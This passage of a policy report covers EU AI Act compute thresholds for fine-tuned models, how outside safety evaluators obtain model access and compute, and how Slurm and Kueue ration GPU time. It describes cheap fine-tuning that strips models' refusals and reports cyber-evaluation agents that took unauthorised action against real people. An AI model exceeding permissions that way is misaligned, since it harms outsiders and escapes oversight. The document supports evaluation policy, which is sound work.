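| Fallback for other models | 3.3 × 10^22 | 23,000 | $130,000 |
| OpenAI's imagined attacker, at $1 million | 2.6 × 10^23 | 180,000 | $1 million |
| Fallback for systemic-risk models | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $13 million |

A million dollars of fine-tuning would cross the one-third line only if the original model had taken less than about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Where the systemic-risk fallback applies, even $10 million of fine-tuning would not reach the threshold. The fallback is a hundred times higher for systemic-risk models than for others, so a modifier who doesn't know the original compute can use the most fine-tuning compute on the most capable models without crossing the threshold.

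Another gap is that the 6.9-billion-parameter models fall below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to indicate a general-purpose model. Training them took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a modification that just crossed the one-third threshold would bring the total to only about 3 × 10^22.

### Why the threshold is so high

Legislators adopted training compute as a measure because it roughly tracks what a new model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Neither advantage applies well to fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model starts with the abilities it gained in its original training, and a small amount of further training can expose or redirect them. The compute used for fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is.

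The Commission partly concedes this in its guidelines, where it calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It chose the one-third figure because it expects a model modified with that much compute to change significantly, which doesn't rule out significant changes from less. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a practical reason for a high threshold: it spares most fine-tuning from provider duties and lets developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Even above the threshold, someone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking, since it expects people to use more compute for modifications over time. Reinforcement learning could cause that increase.

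The Commission's reason for making the threshold relative is less convincing. It argues that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally. This is right about parameters, but a relative threshold also rises with the amount of training text. If a model was trained on ten times as much text, someone can fine-tune it on ten times as many tokens before reaching the threshold, although harmful material is no harder for it to learn from.

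The criterion does make sense for deciding who should document a model's training data or answer for a new product, but it was never meant to catch attackers. Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market, and someone who secretly fine-tunes a model to attack a company usually doesn't do that. This requirement also protects evaluators, because creating a worst-case version of a model that never leaves a test cluster would not normally make them providers.

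Lowering the threshold would not fix the problem. To cover the $50 attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models, it would have to fall from one third of the original compute to about one two-thousandth. A threshold that low would also cover a large amount of ordinary commercial fine-tuning, and removing a model's refusals would still use too little compute to reach it.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) objects that the one-third compute criterion may not capture low-compute modifications that change a model's risks, and that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original compute. But it also points out that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly. The FAQ obscures this by describing the criterion as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider. A company that relied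 on the FAQ alone could conclude that a dangerous low-compute modification was outside the rules, although the guidelines leave room for the opposite view.

### What changed in 2026

The one-third criterion still appears to apply. The EU amended the AI Act in July but kept the original timetable for its rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In late August, the European Commission still offered the July 2025 guidelines on its download page. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

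The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, also published new answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the answers link modifiers' responsibilities to how much they change the model and who has operational control of the resulting system. That could matter when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, because the developer usually keeps the weights.

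These numbers could still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the 10^25 threshold would also raise the fallback for systemic-risk models. The criteria for systemic risk were a lower priority in the same note. They matter because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

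### What could complement a compute threshold

Regulators could also judge modified models by what they can do. Toh and Jain propose using training compute only to set a minimum level of control, and using dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether a model belongs in the most restricted tier. The Commission could move in this direction, since the guidelines mention benchmarks as a possible future test of whether a model is general-purpose.

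Testing every modified model would be impractical, though. The cyber evaluation budgeted earlier costs at least $38,000, hundreds of times as much as the $50 fine-tuning run. A small business wouldn't pay that to check a customer-service model, and an attacker wouldn't run the test at all.

It makes more sense for the original developer to test the model under fine-tuning before releasing the weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend. One set of tests can then inform a release decision that affects thousands of later versions. EU law may already support this approach. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies the provider should anticipate the effects of at least some smaller modifications, and its duty to assess systemic risks also applies to open-weight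 models.

Such tests have to match what attackers can afford. A developer that tries only a $50 attack learns little about a $1 million one, and a result from 2025 may not hold once better training methods or specialist datasets appear. Toh and Jain would make access depend partly on whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, but a developer can show this only for the attacks it has tried. Releasing a model in stages, which Casper and colleagues list among the open technical problems, would give the developer time to try more attacks while it can still withhold the weights.

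Compute providers can add controls for larger jobs. They could set quotas by type of work to limit reinforcement-learning runs that need thousands of GPU-hours, and monitoring might detect undeclared runs.

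## Who gives outside evaluators compute today, and on what terms?

Outside evaluators can get compute from the model's developer, a government institute's budget, a public research cluster or a charity. Only the developer can provide access to a closed model. Public clusters provide GPU-hours, which are useful mainly for testing open-weight models. Their published rules rarely mention dangerous-capability work.

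### Developers

When an evaluator tests a closed model, inference runs on hardware the developer controls. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what the developer can grant into three categories: access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

They distinguish three depths of model access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on its own data. White-box access shows everything the model computes and lets the evaluator choose the objective for the fine-tuning. The information can cover the training data, the deployment settings, the developer's own test results and its safeguards.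 Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, versions without refusals, the model's written reasoning and a switch for the safety filters | Mostly outlines | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens | Adds deployment settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
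| AL3 | Adds full access to the internals and fine-tuning with a custom objective | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to its "more innovative" methods, but accept that others may read the code differently. They think developers could offer AL2 today without much security risk, because the evaluator can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

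As of January 2026, developers were giving outside evaluators less time than even AL1 calls for. Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given any evaluator more than 20 business days.

The taxonomy has no category for compute and doesn't specify who pays for it. The developer always provides the chips for a closed model, but it can charge the evaluator its normal price or nothing. Either way, it controls the rate limits, which cap how many requests an evaluator can send in a given period and so act as a compute quota. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who could run only one attempt at a time would finish about four in a week and 16 in 20 business days. A promise of 20 days is therefore much more useful with a stated number of tokens or parallel runs.

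Deeper access can sometimes reduce the compute an evaluation needs. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples for a statistically sound result. This helps most when the answer is short, as in a multiple-choice test. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a network still has to run the whole attack.

Fine-tuning makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer, because the evaluator can't take closed weights to a cheaper cluster. AL2 covers training on the evaluator's own data. Reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss would probably need the custom objective in AL3, and Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Cost is also an obstacle, since the earlier example of training on long hacking attempts came to $2.7 million, a large sum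 to ask a developer to spend on testing its own product. Worst-case fine-tuning of closed models is therefore likely to remain something developers do themselves.

### Government evaluators

AISI is clearly better funded than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million (about $480 million) and CAISI's funding at about $10 million for 2026. The British figure probably covers several years, so the yearly gap is smaller than it looks.

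CAISI's annual budget of $10 million is small for this work. A tenth of it would rent H100s for about 180,000 hours at $5.60 an hour, the same amount that Wallace and colleagues' hypothetical attacker could buy. Testing 20 models at $164,000 each, the upper estimate from the evaluation budget worked out earlier, would use about a third of the annual budget.

Government evaluators also depend on developers for access to closed models. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters. It runs the agents' tools and targets in its own research environment, on virtual machines isolated from its other systems.

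An institute can host open-weight models itself. AISI's list of what it needs for evaluations at scale includes compute to host models, somewhere to run untrusted code, and a way to audit its calls to model providers. Besides the open-weight tests described earlier, AISI published in 2026 a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Little is public about CAISI's hardware. AISI has a documented link to Isambard, a group of supercomputers at the University of Bristol. A diagram in *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides from the UK research council STFC, lists the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time) among the holders of capacity on the machines but does not give its share. The University of Bristol's *Grant Terms* name AISI's predecessor, the Frontier Model Taskforce, among the public bodies that the newer machine, Isambard-AI,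 should serve, and list AI safety research among the machine's purposes. The university's *Isambard AI Project Description* also includes support for research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety".

An independent evaluator can't simply draw on AISI's share, however. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing runs Isambard-AI but doesn't decide who gets time on it. Its guide, *Applying for Access*, directs applicants to the government's research programme, its Sovereign AI scheme for start-ups, and the university. None of these offers a separate route for safety testing, so an independent evaluator has to compete with all other applicants.

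### The UK's public clusters

The UK government's programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs it with the department responsible for science. AIRR consists of Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Zenith, a Cambridge machine built with AMD, which replaced the older Dawn in October 2026. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes a third machine, a £750 million national supercomputer that will join the programme in 2030.

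The smallest grant comes through the Gateway route. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* caps it at 10,000 GPU-hours, to be used within three months. One member of the delivery team lightly reviews each application for novelty, expected outputs and fit with government policy. If there aren't enough hours for all the good applications, the team draws lots, with priority for new users. The target is to give successful applicants access within a month of applying. Anyone who has used over 90 percent of the grant and has time left can ask once for another 50 percent.

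Rapid Access offers 20,000 GPU-hours over the same period, but only to UK-registered businesses of up to medium size that are developing AI products. An evaluation company might qualify if it were developing a testing product, but a charity would not.

The large grants come through Open Access. The government's guidance, *AI open access call*, offers each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months, from a total of about 8 million. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, and partial lotteries help decide among the strong ones. The call closed on 17 July 2026. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* notes that this route has fixed deadlines, while the two smaller routes accept applications continuously. An evaluator who learns of an important new model just after a deadline therefore can't get a large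 grant in time to test it.

According to UKRI, Gateway accepts businesses of any size, charities, non-profits, universities and public research bodies. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* says projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, so a foreign evaluator would normally need a British partner.

The programme provides no money, and applicants outside academia also have to meet part of the project's cost. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the compute can make up at most 70 percent of a small organisation's eligible costs. If UKRI valued a GPU-hour at $5.60, a small non-profit would have to find at least $24,000 elsewhere with a Gateway grant, or about $3.4 million with the largest Open Access grant. Academic institutions are exempt, so evaluators have a strong reason to work through a university.

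None of these calls lists dangerous-capability evaluation as an eligible or a forbidden topic. It could fit under Gateway, which covers benchmarking and research on resistance to adversarial attacks. Open Access would be harder, because its assessors score proposals on how well they match the priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. A project to train a powerful biological model could match these areas more easily than one to test whether such a model is dangerous.

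Other calls have been more open. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, published early in the programme, gave AI safety as an example of suitable basic research. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* included defence and national security among its priorities. The government can also direct large amounts of compute to purposes it favours. Tarre (2026) reports in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that one start-up received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model.

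### What the UK grants amount to

Isambard-AI's GH200s each contain a GPU similar to an H100, so the earlier figure of 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour is a reasonable approximation. That figure is for 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation. An hour on Zenith would need a separate conversion. The values below again use $5.60 an hour.

| Grant | GPU-hours | FLOP | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | $56,000 |
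| Gateway with the top-up | 15,000 | 2.1 × 10^22 | $84,000 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10^22 | $112,000 |
| Smallest Open Access grant | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10^22 | $280,000 |
| Largest Open Access grant | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | $7.8 million |
| Whole Open Access call | 8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $45 million |

The dollar values can't be compared directly with the evaluation budget of $38,000 to $164,000, because that budget paid for tokens from developers and GPU-hours don't provide access to a closed model. For an open-weight model, the comparison requires converting tokens into GPU-hours. Suppose an evaluator hosts a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and runs the 355 capture-the-flag attempts from the earlier budget, each to the cap of 50 million tokens. The attempts would use about 18 billion tokens in total and, at two operations per parameter and 10 percent utilisation,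 take about 10,000 GPU-hours.

A Gateway grant would therefore cover roughly one pass through the suite. The six passes in the earlier budget would take about 60,000 hours, which only Open Access can supply. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because software can reuse much of its work on text the model has already read, while very long transcripts add computation that the formula leaves out. Memory can also be a constraint. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* lists about 864 gigabytes per four-chip node, so a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each wouldn't fit on a single node.

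Fine-tuning needs much less compute. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 9 H100-hours, so a Gateway grant would cover more than a thousand attacks of that size, or two runs of the smaller reinforcement-learning example at 4,700 hours each. The programme's lightest review therefore applies to a grant that is barely enough for a thorough evaluation but more than enough for several kinds of dangerous fine-tuning.

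The largest Open Access grant provides nearly eight times the compute that Wallace and colleagues' attacker could buy with a million dollars. It would be enough to run the 470,000-hour reinforcement-learning example with long hacking attempts almost three times. But it is only about 60 percent of the EU's fallback threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The fallback threshold for modifying other models is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Gateway and Rapid Access grants stay below that threshold, while any Open Access grant could exceed it.

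These comparisons depend on the utilisation and number format used to convert GPU-hours to FLOP. At about 67 percent utilisation, the largest grant would reach the systemic-risk fallback, though few real jobs run that efficiently. The number format matters more. The university advertises over 21 exaflops (21 × 10^18 FLOP per second) of AI performance for the whole machine, but Computer Weekly specifies that this is for 8-bit arithmetic. Using the advertised speed would put the largest grant at almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the threshold. Anyone comparing a grant in GPU-hours with a legal limit in FLOP should therefore state the number format and the utilisation.

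### The terms of use on Isambard-AI

Once a project has its compute hours, the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* apply. Users may work only on the approved project and must not send malicious software, try to breach the machine's security or use the machine for illegal purposes. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* also bans anything that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits. Neither document has a clause on dangerous-capability tests.

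A contained hacking test would probably be allowed, because the Act's central offence is unauthorised access and an evaluator who attacks their own simulated network has authorised the access. The risk is that the agent leaves the simulation. AISI left internet access on for one set of 122 runs because a human attacker would have it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. On Isambard-AI, the user would be responsible for such an incident, and the university could suspend the project.

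The publication terms are a poor fit for this work because users agree to share the useful results of their research with the public, with no exception for dangerous results. An evaluator who trained a worst-case version of an open-weight model could argue that the safety finding is a useful result and the weights are not. UKRI would very likely agree, but the evaluator would want written confirmation first.

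Another clause limits the work to material classified no higher than OFFICIAL, the lowest UK security classification. Users can handle information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if they apply their own controls. Biological or cyber evaluations that rely on secret intelligence would have to run elsewhere, even if AISI still holds a share of the machine.

The centre could adapt a procedure it already has. Researchers who need to store terrorist material for legitimate work must get written permission from an ethics committee, and the centre's director and the university's security staff then receive notice of the approval. With a similar procedure for dangerous-capability work, evaluators would know whether their work is permitted, and the operator would have a record of who is doing what. At present, evaluators have to describe the work in their application, and someone could still object after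 it has started.

UKRI and the department can pause approved Open Access projects for high-priority work or urgent national needs. The guidance doesn't define an urgent national need, but an urgent safety evaluation might count as one, in which case the clause would help evaluators.

### Public programmes elsewhere

Researchers can also submit proposals for free access to the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). According to a San Diego State University guide, NAIRR can supply compute time, cloud credits and credits for commercial model interfaces. The interface credits let evaluators test closed models, which a UK grant can't do.

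California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a consortium to design a public cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI factories, which are built around public supercomputers, are already operating and mainly serve start-ups and smaller companies. An evaluation start-up might fit that description, but the factories are meant to support industrial innovation, so it is as unclear as in the UK whether dangerous-capability work would qualify.

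### A charitable cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lends a cluster specifically for safety research. An earlier version of CAIS's *Compute Cluster* gives the cluster's size as 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 80 H100s. Running nonstop for a year, they would provide about 700,000 H100-hours for all the cluster's users combined, half as much as the largest UK grant.

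Its terms are otherwise generous. According to CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*, approved projects have no limit on GPU-hours. Each lead researcher can add four collaborators, and access lasts for one or two four-month periods before the team must apply for an extension. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and a test as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would finish just within that limit.

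CAIS, a charity, accepts new outside applicants only if they already have a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Schmidt Sciences therefore does much of the selection.

CAIS comes closest to making dangerous-capability work eligible. It allows only safety research and is particularly interested in how well language models withstand adversarial attacks. In one of the papers it has supported, researchers cheaply removed nearly all of Llama 2's refusals, so CAIS has accepted work that removes a model's safeguards to demonstrate a risk.

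The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) might not provide compute for training that makes a model more skilled. It excludes work that improves general capabilities, such as reasoning or sequential decision-making, even if safety improves as a result, because it doesn't want safety grants to speed up AI development. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous an open-weight model could become may have to train it to plan and use tools better, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAIS staff would decide whether that counts as safety research or excluded capabilities work.

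### Supplying models as well as hardware

Under an older proposal, public programmes would supply access to models as well as raw compute. The proposal grew out of work on "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model's weights but gives researchers controlled use of the model through an interface. Charnock and colleagues cite papers on the idea from 2022 and 2023.

NAIRR's credits help, but they normally buy the same product that any customer can buy, with its safeguards on. To be useful for dangerous-capability evaluation, a public programme would have to negotiate for generous rate limits, model versions without refusals and, ideally, fine-tuning access. Developers would have to agree, and they have good reason to worry about who gets such a model. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to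 work out how to secure this kind of access. Google supported the project.

A public cluster could host the leading open-weight models under their licences, without further permission, and give approved evaluators an allowance of tokens. Teams wouldn't have to use part of a small grant to get a very large model running, and many evaluators could share the same chips, which would then sit idle less often. The operator could also offer most users an unmodified model and reserve fine-tuning for projects that have justified it, a distinction that a plain grant of GPU-hours doesn't make. Evaluators who need to alter a model or inspect its internals would still need direct use of the hardware.

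## How do shared clusters ration accelerator time?

A project granted GPU-hours on a cluster shares the chips with other projects, so software called a scheduler determines when and where each job runs. Many research supercomputers use Slurm, an open-source scheduler maintained by the company SchedMD. Companies often run AI work on Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs across many machines, and can add job queues and quotas with Kueue.

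### From a submitted job to a running one

A researcher who wants eight GPUs for 20 hours writes a short script that starts her program. She submits the script to Slurm and specifies the number of GPUs, a time limit, the account to charge and a partition. The account is her project's budget, not her login. A partition is a set of machines with its own rules, such as a maximum running time.

Slurm looks up the user's "association", the combination of cluster, account and user to which the operator attaches limits. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the operator has to turn on enforcement. Otherwise, Slurm won't reject a job for lacking an association in the database.

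An accepted job joins the queue. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt (displace) running jobs, then jobs with a reservation, then jobs in higher-tier partitions. The priority score decides the order only among jobs that tie on all three criteria, so the job with the highest score can still wait behind one from a higher-tier partition.

Once enough chips are free, Slurm starts the script and tracks how long it runs. The job ends when the program finishes, fails or reaches its time limit, and Slurm keeps a record of the job.

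### Hard limits and budgets

Operators can set limits on a single job, a user or a whole group. What happens at the limit depends on which one it is:

| Applies to | Limit | What Slurm does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One job | Running time | Refuses the job at submission |
| One user | Jobs waiting or running | Refuses further submissions |
| One group | GPUs in use at once | Holds new jobs until the group's other jobs release chips |
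| One group | Total GPU-minutes | Kills the group's running jobs and starts no new ones |

Killing a job that is nearly finished wastes the accelerator time it has used. Slurm therefore has a "safe" mode, in which it starts a job only if the remaining budget covers the job's full time limit. Once the job starts, Slurm won't kill it for exceeding a limit, even if the operator lowers the limit later.

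The total in the last row is less strict than it looks. By default, Slurm gradually forgets past usage, with a half-life of seven days, and it applies this decay to the group's budget as well. A group that uses chips at a steady rate can therefore keep going indefinitely if it stays below:

daily use = budget × ln 2 / half-life in days

A group with a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours could use about 990 GPU-hours a day, equivalent to 41 GPUs running nonstop. Over 90 days, that comes to about 89,000 GPU-hours, almost nine times its nominal budget. An operator who wants a fixed total has to turn off the decay of past usage, either for the whole cluster (with a regular reset) or for a particular "quality of service", a label that gives jobs their own priority and limits. The label can also set a usage factor in Slurm, which makes each hour count double if set to 2 and not count at all if set to 0.

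For most types of limit, Slurm resolves conflicts by applying the first one it finds in a fixed order, even if a later one is stricter. In one of SchedMD's examples, a user whose own association allows four running jobs can run 20 because the partition allows 20. With group limits, however, a stricter limit on the account still applies.

Users can also get around limits on specific chip types. If the operator limits a user to one GPU of a named model, the user can ask for two GPUs without naming a model and may receive two of the restricted kind. SchedMD's remedy is a small program that rejects requests that don't name a model.

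Lowering a limit in Slurm doesn't stop jobs that are already running, but deleting an association immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs.

### Priority and fair share

Slurm calculates a job's priority by adding factors between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses. The factors include how long the job has waited, how large it is and how much compute time its group has used recently. The recent-usage factor, called fair share, often has the largest weight.

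SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the traditional formula, here in its simplest form:

fair-share factor = 2^(−usage / share)

The share is the fraction of the machine promised to the group. The usage is the group's fraction of all recent use, after decay. For a group with a quarter share:

| Fraction of recent use | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^0 | 1 |
| One eighth | 2^(−0.5) | 0.71 |
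| One quarter | 2^(−1) | 0.5 |
| One half | 2^(−2) | 0.25 |
| All of it | 2^(−4) | 0.06 |

A group that has used exactly its share has a fair-share factor of 0.5. SchedMD's sample settings give fair share a weight of 10,000 and waiting time a weight of 1,000, with the waiting factor reaching its maximum after two weeks. A job from the group that used half the machine would score at most 2,500 + 1,000 = 3,500. A new job from the group that used an eighth would score about 7,100 and go first, other things being equal.

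Heavy users regain priority as their past usage decays. If the group that used half the machine stops for two weeks while total use stays level, its share of recorded usage falls from half to an eighth, and its fair-share factor rises from 0.25 to 0.71. Operators can make this recovery much faster by shortening the half-life. In SchedMD's *Ticket 22138* (2025), a support engineer calculated that a half-life of one day would erase 96.9 percent of an idle user's past usage in five days.

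A user's score depends partly on how much their colleagues have used. In one SchedMD example, a user who has never run a job scores only 0.125 because others in the same part of the account tree have used more than their share.

Slurm stopped using the classic formula by default in release 19.05. The newer method, described in SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, divides share by usage at each level of the account tree, so the two groups in the example would get 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.25 / 0.125 = 2. Slurm sorts the accounts by this number and ranks their users in that order. A user's final factor is their rank divided by the number of users, with the top user receiving 1. Everyone in an under-served account therefore ranks above everyone in a better-served sibling account, whereas under the classic formula a heavy user could lower the factors of light users in the same account.

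Neither method limits how much total time a group can use. Fair share only changes the order of the queue, and a group far above its share can still run jobs when the chips would otherwise be idle.

By default, Slurm measures usage as processor cores multiplied by time, which leaves out GPUs, the most expensive part of an AI cluster. A job with four cores and eight GPUs counts the same as an equally long job with four cores and no GPU. Operators can correct this with billing weights. Arizona State University's *Slurm Fairshare Score* counts an A100 GPU as 25 cores and every 4 gigabytes of memory as one core. A four-hour job with one core, 4 gigabytes of memory and one A100 therefore counts as 27 × 4 = 108 core-hour equivalents.

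### Sharing several resources at once

Billing weights combine different resources into one number, but the weights are somewhat arbitrary. A different approach starts from max-min fairness, the usual rule for dividing a single resource. Under this rule, three users who all want as much as possible get a third each. If one wants only 20 percent, that user gets it and the other two get 40 percent each.

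*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended this rule to several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and the method tries to equalise these fractions across users.

Their original example has 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 gigabyte. One of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the CPUs but 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of B's takes 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is CPUs. The scheduler keeps giving the next task to whoever has the smaller dominant share:

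| Next task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs used | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each user has two thirds of the machine's supply of their dominant resource. An equal split would have given each user 4.5 CPUs and 9 gigabytes, enough for A to run two whole tasks and B to run one.

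Ghodsi and colleagues prove that, under this method, no user would do better with an equal split of the machine, and no user can get more by lying about what their tasks need. The method is also envy-free, meaning no user would prefer someone else's allocation, and Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can get more without someone else getting less. In the example, 4 gigabytes of memory go unused because no CPU is free to run another task.

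These guarantees treat each account as a separate user. Someone who opens a second account under another name gets a second share, and only an identity check can prevent that. On a GPU cluster, the method may also come close to simply dividing up the GPUs, because GPUs are likely to be the dominant resource for most AI jobs.

### Filling gaps, reserving chips and displacing jobs

Running jobs in strict priority order would leave chips idle. If 48 of a cluster's 64 GPUs are busy for another ten hours and the first job in the queue needs all 64, the other 16 would go unused until then. Slurm's backfill scheduler lets a smaller job use them if this doesn't delay any higher-priority job. In this example, a 16-GPU job can start at once only if its time limit is no more than ten hours.

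Backfill therefore depends on the time limits users set. Users who request far more time than they need may wait longer, but if they request too little, their job may be stopped before it finishes. SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* gives a default planning window of one day and advises operators to make it at least as long as the longest job they allow, because otherwise large jobs may never start. A cluster that allowed jobs as long as GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy would need a window much longer than the default.

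Backfill is also slower than ordinary scheduling. According to Michigan State University's *How Jobs are Scheduled*, the university's main scheduler runs about every two seconds and stops at the first job it can't start. The backfill scheduler goes through the entire queue, which takes from two minutes to more than 15.

An operator can also reserve machines for named users or accounts for a fixed period. Jobs that use the reservation go ahead of others in the same partition, but by default they have to fit within the reservation's time and size. A reservation gives an evaluator a dependable start date, but the chips may sit unused. NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre, charges the project for as long as the reservation lasts, whether or not it runs anything. A project that reserves two nodes for five hours and cancels after three is charged six node-hours.

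According to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, Slurm divides a reservation's unused time equally among the users entitled to the reservation. If two people could have used the time and neither did, the usage report assigns half to each. Recorded usage can therefore include hours in which a project computed nothing.

Preemption frees chips faster by letting an urgent job displace running ones. According to SchedMD's *Preemption*, Slurm can cancel the displaced job, return it to the queue, or suspend it and resume it later. Preemption is off by default. When an operator turns it on, displaced jobs get no grace period unless the operator sets one. The operator can also guarantee each job a minimum running time.

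Displaced jobs need checkpoints, or saved copies of their progress. At the University of Pittsburgh, a displaced job has 30 seconds to write one before Slurm kills it (*Preemptible Partitions*). The University of Utah warns that a job returned to the queue starts over unless it can resume from a checkpoint. Fine-tuning software commonly saves the model's weights at intervals, so an interrupted run may lose little work. A long hacking test is harder to save, because the evaluator has to preserve the state of the simulated network as well as the transcript.

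### Kueue: quotas that groups can lend

Kueue keeps a job waiting until there is quota for it. A team submits jobs to its own local queue, which feeds a "cluster queue" that holds the quota. The operator can set a separate quota for each "flavor" of a resource, such as each GPU model.

The biggest difference from a Slurm budget is that Kueue's basic quota limits what a team may hold at one time, not the total hours it uses. A team with a quota of eight GPUs can use them continuously, which comes to 17,280 GPU-hours over 90 days. An operator who has promised a project 10,000 GPU-hours would have to track the total separately.

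Teams in the same "cohort" can borrow each other's unused quota. In an example from Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, team A has 9 CPUs and team B has 12, so A can use all 21 while B is idle. If the operator gives A a borrowing limit of 1, A can use only 10. The operator can also restrict how much B lends. A lending limit of 4 would instead reserve 8 CPUs for B and let A use up to 13. The same arithmetic applies to GPUs.

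When B wants back the quota that A has borrowed, A's running jobs finish by default, but B's waiting jobs go ahead of A's new ones. With preemption on, B can displace A's borrowed jobs immediately. An operator who cares more about guaranteed access than about letting jobs finish would turn preemption on.

A team can also have a quota of zero for a type of hardware and still borrow it from a shared pool. Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* shows how to set this up, and how to convert different GPUs into common credits. In its example, one GPU type counts as 10 credits, a stronger type as 40 and a CPU as 1, so a job with two of the weaker GPUs, one of the stronger and one CPU uses 61 credits.

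By default, Kueue requires the operator to list every resource that jobs need. An optional setting makes it ignore unlisted resources. This is convenient, but if the operator adds a new GPU type and forgets to list it, jobs can use it without any quota.

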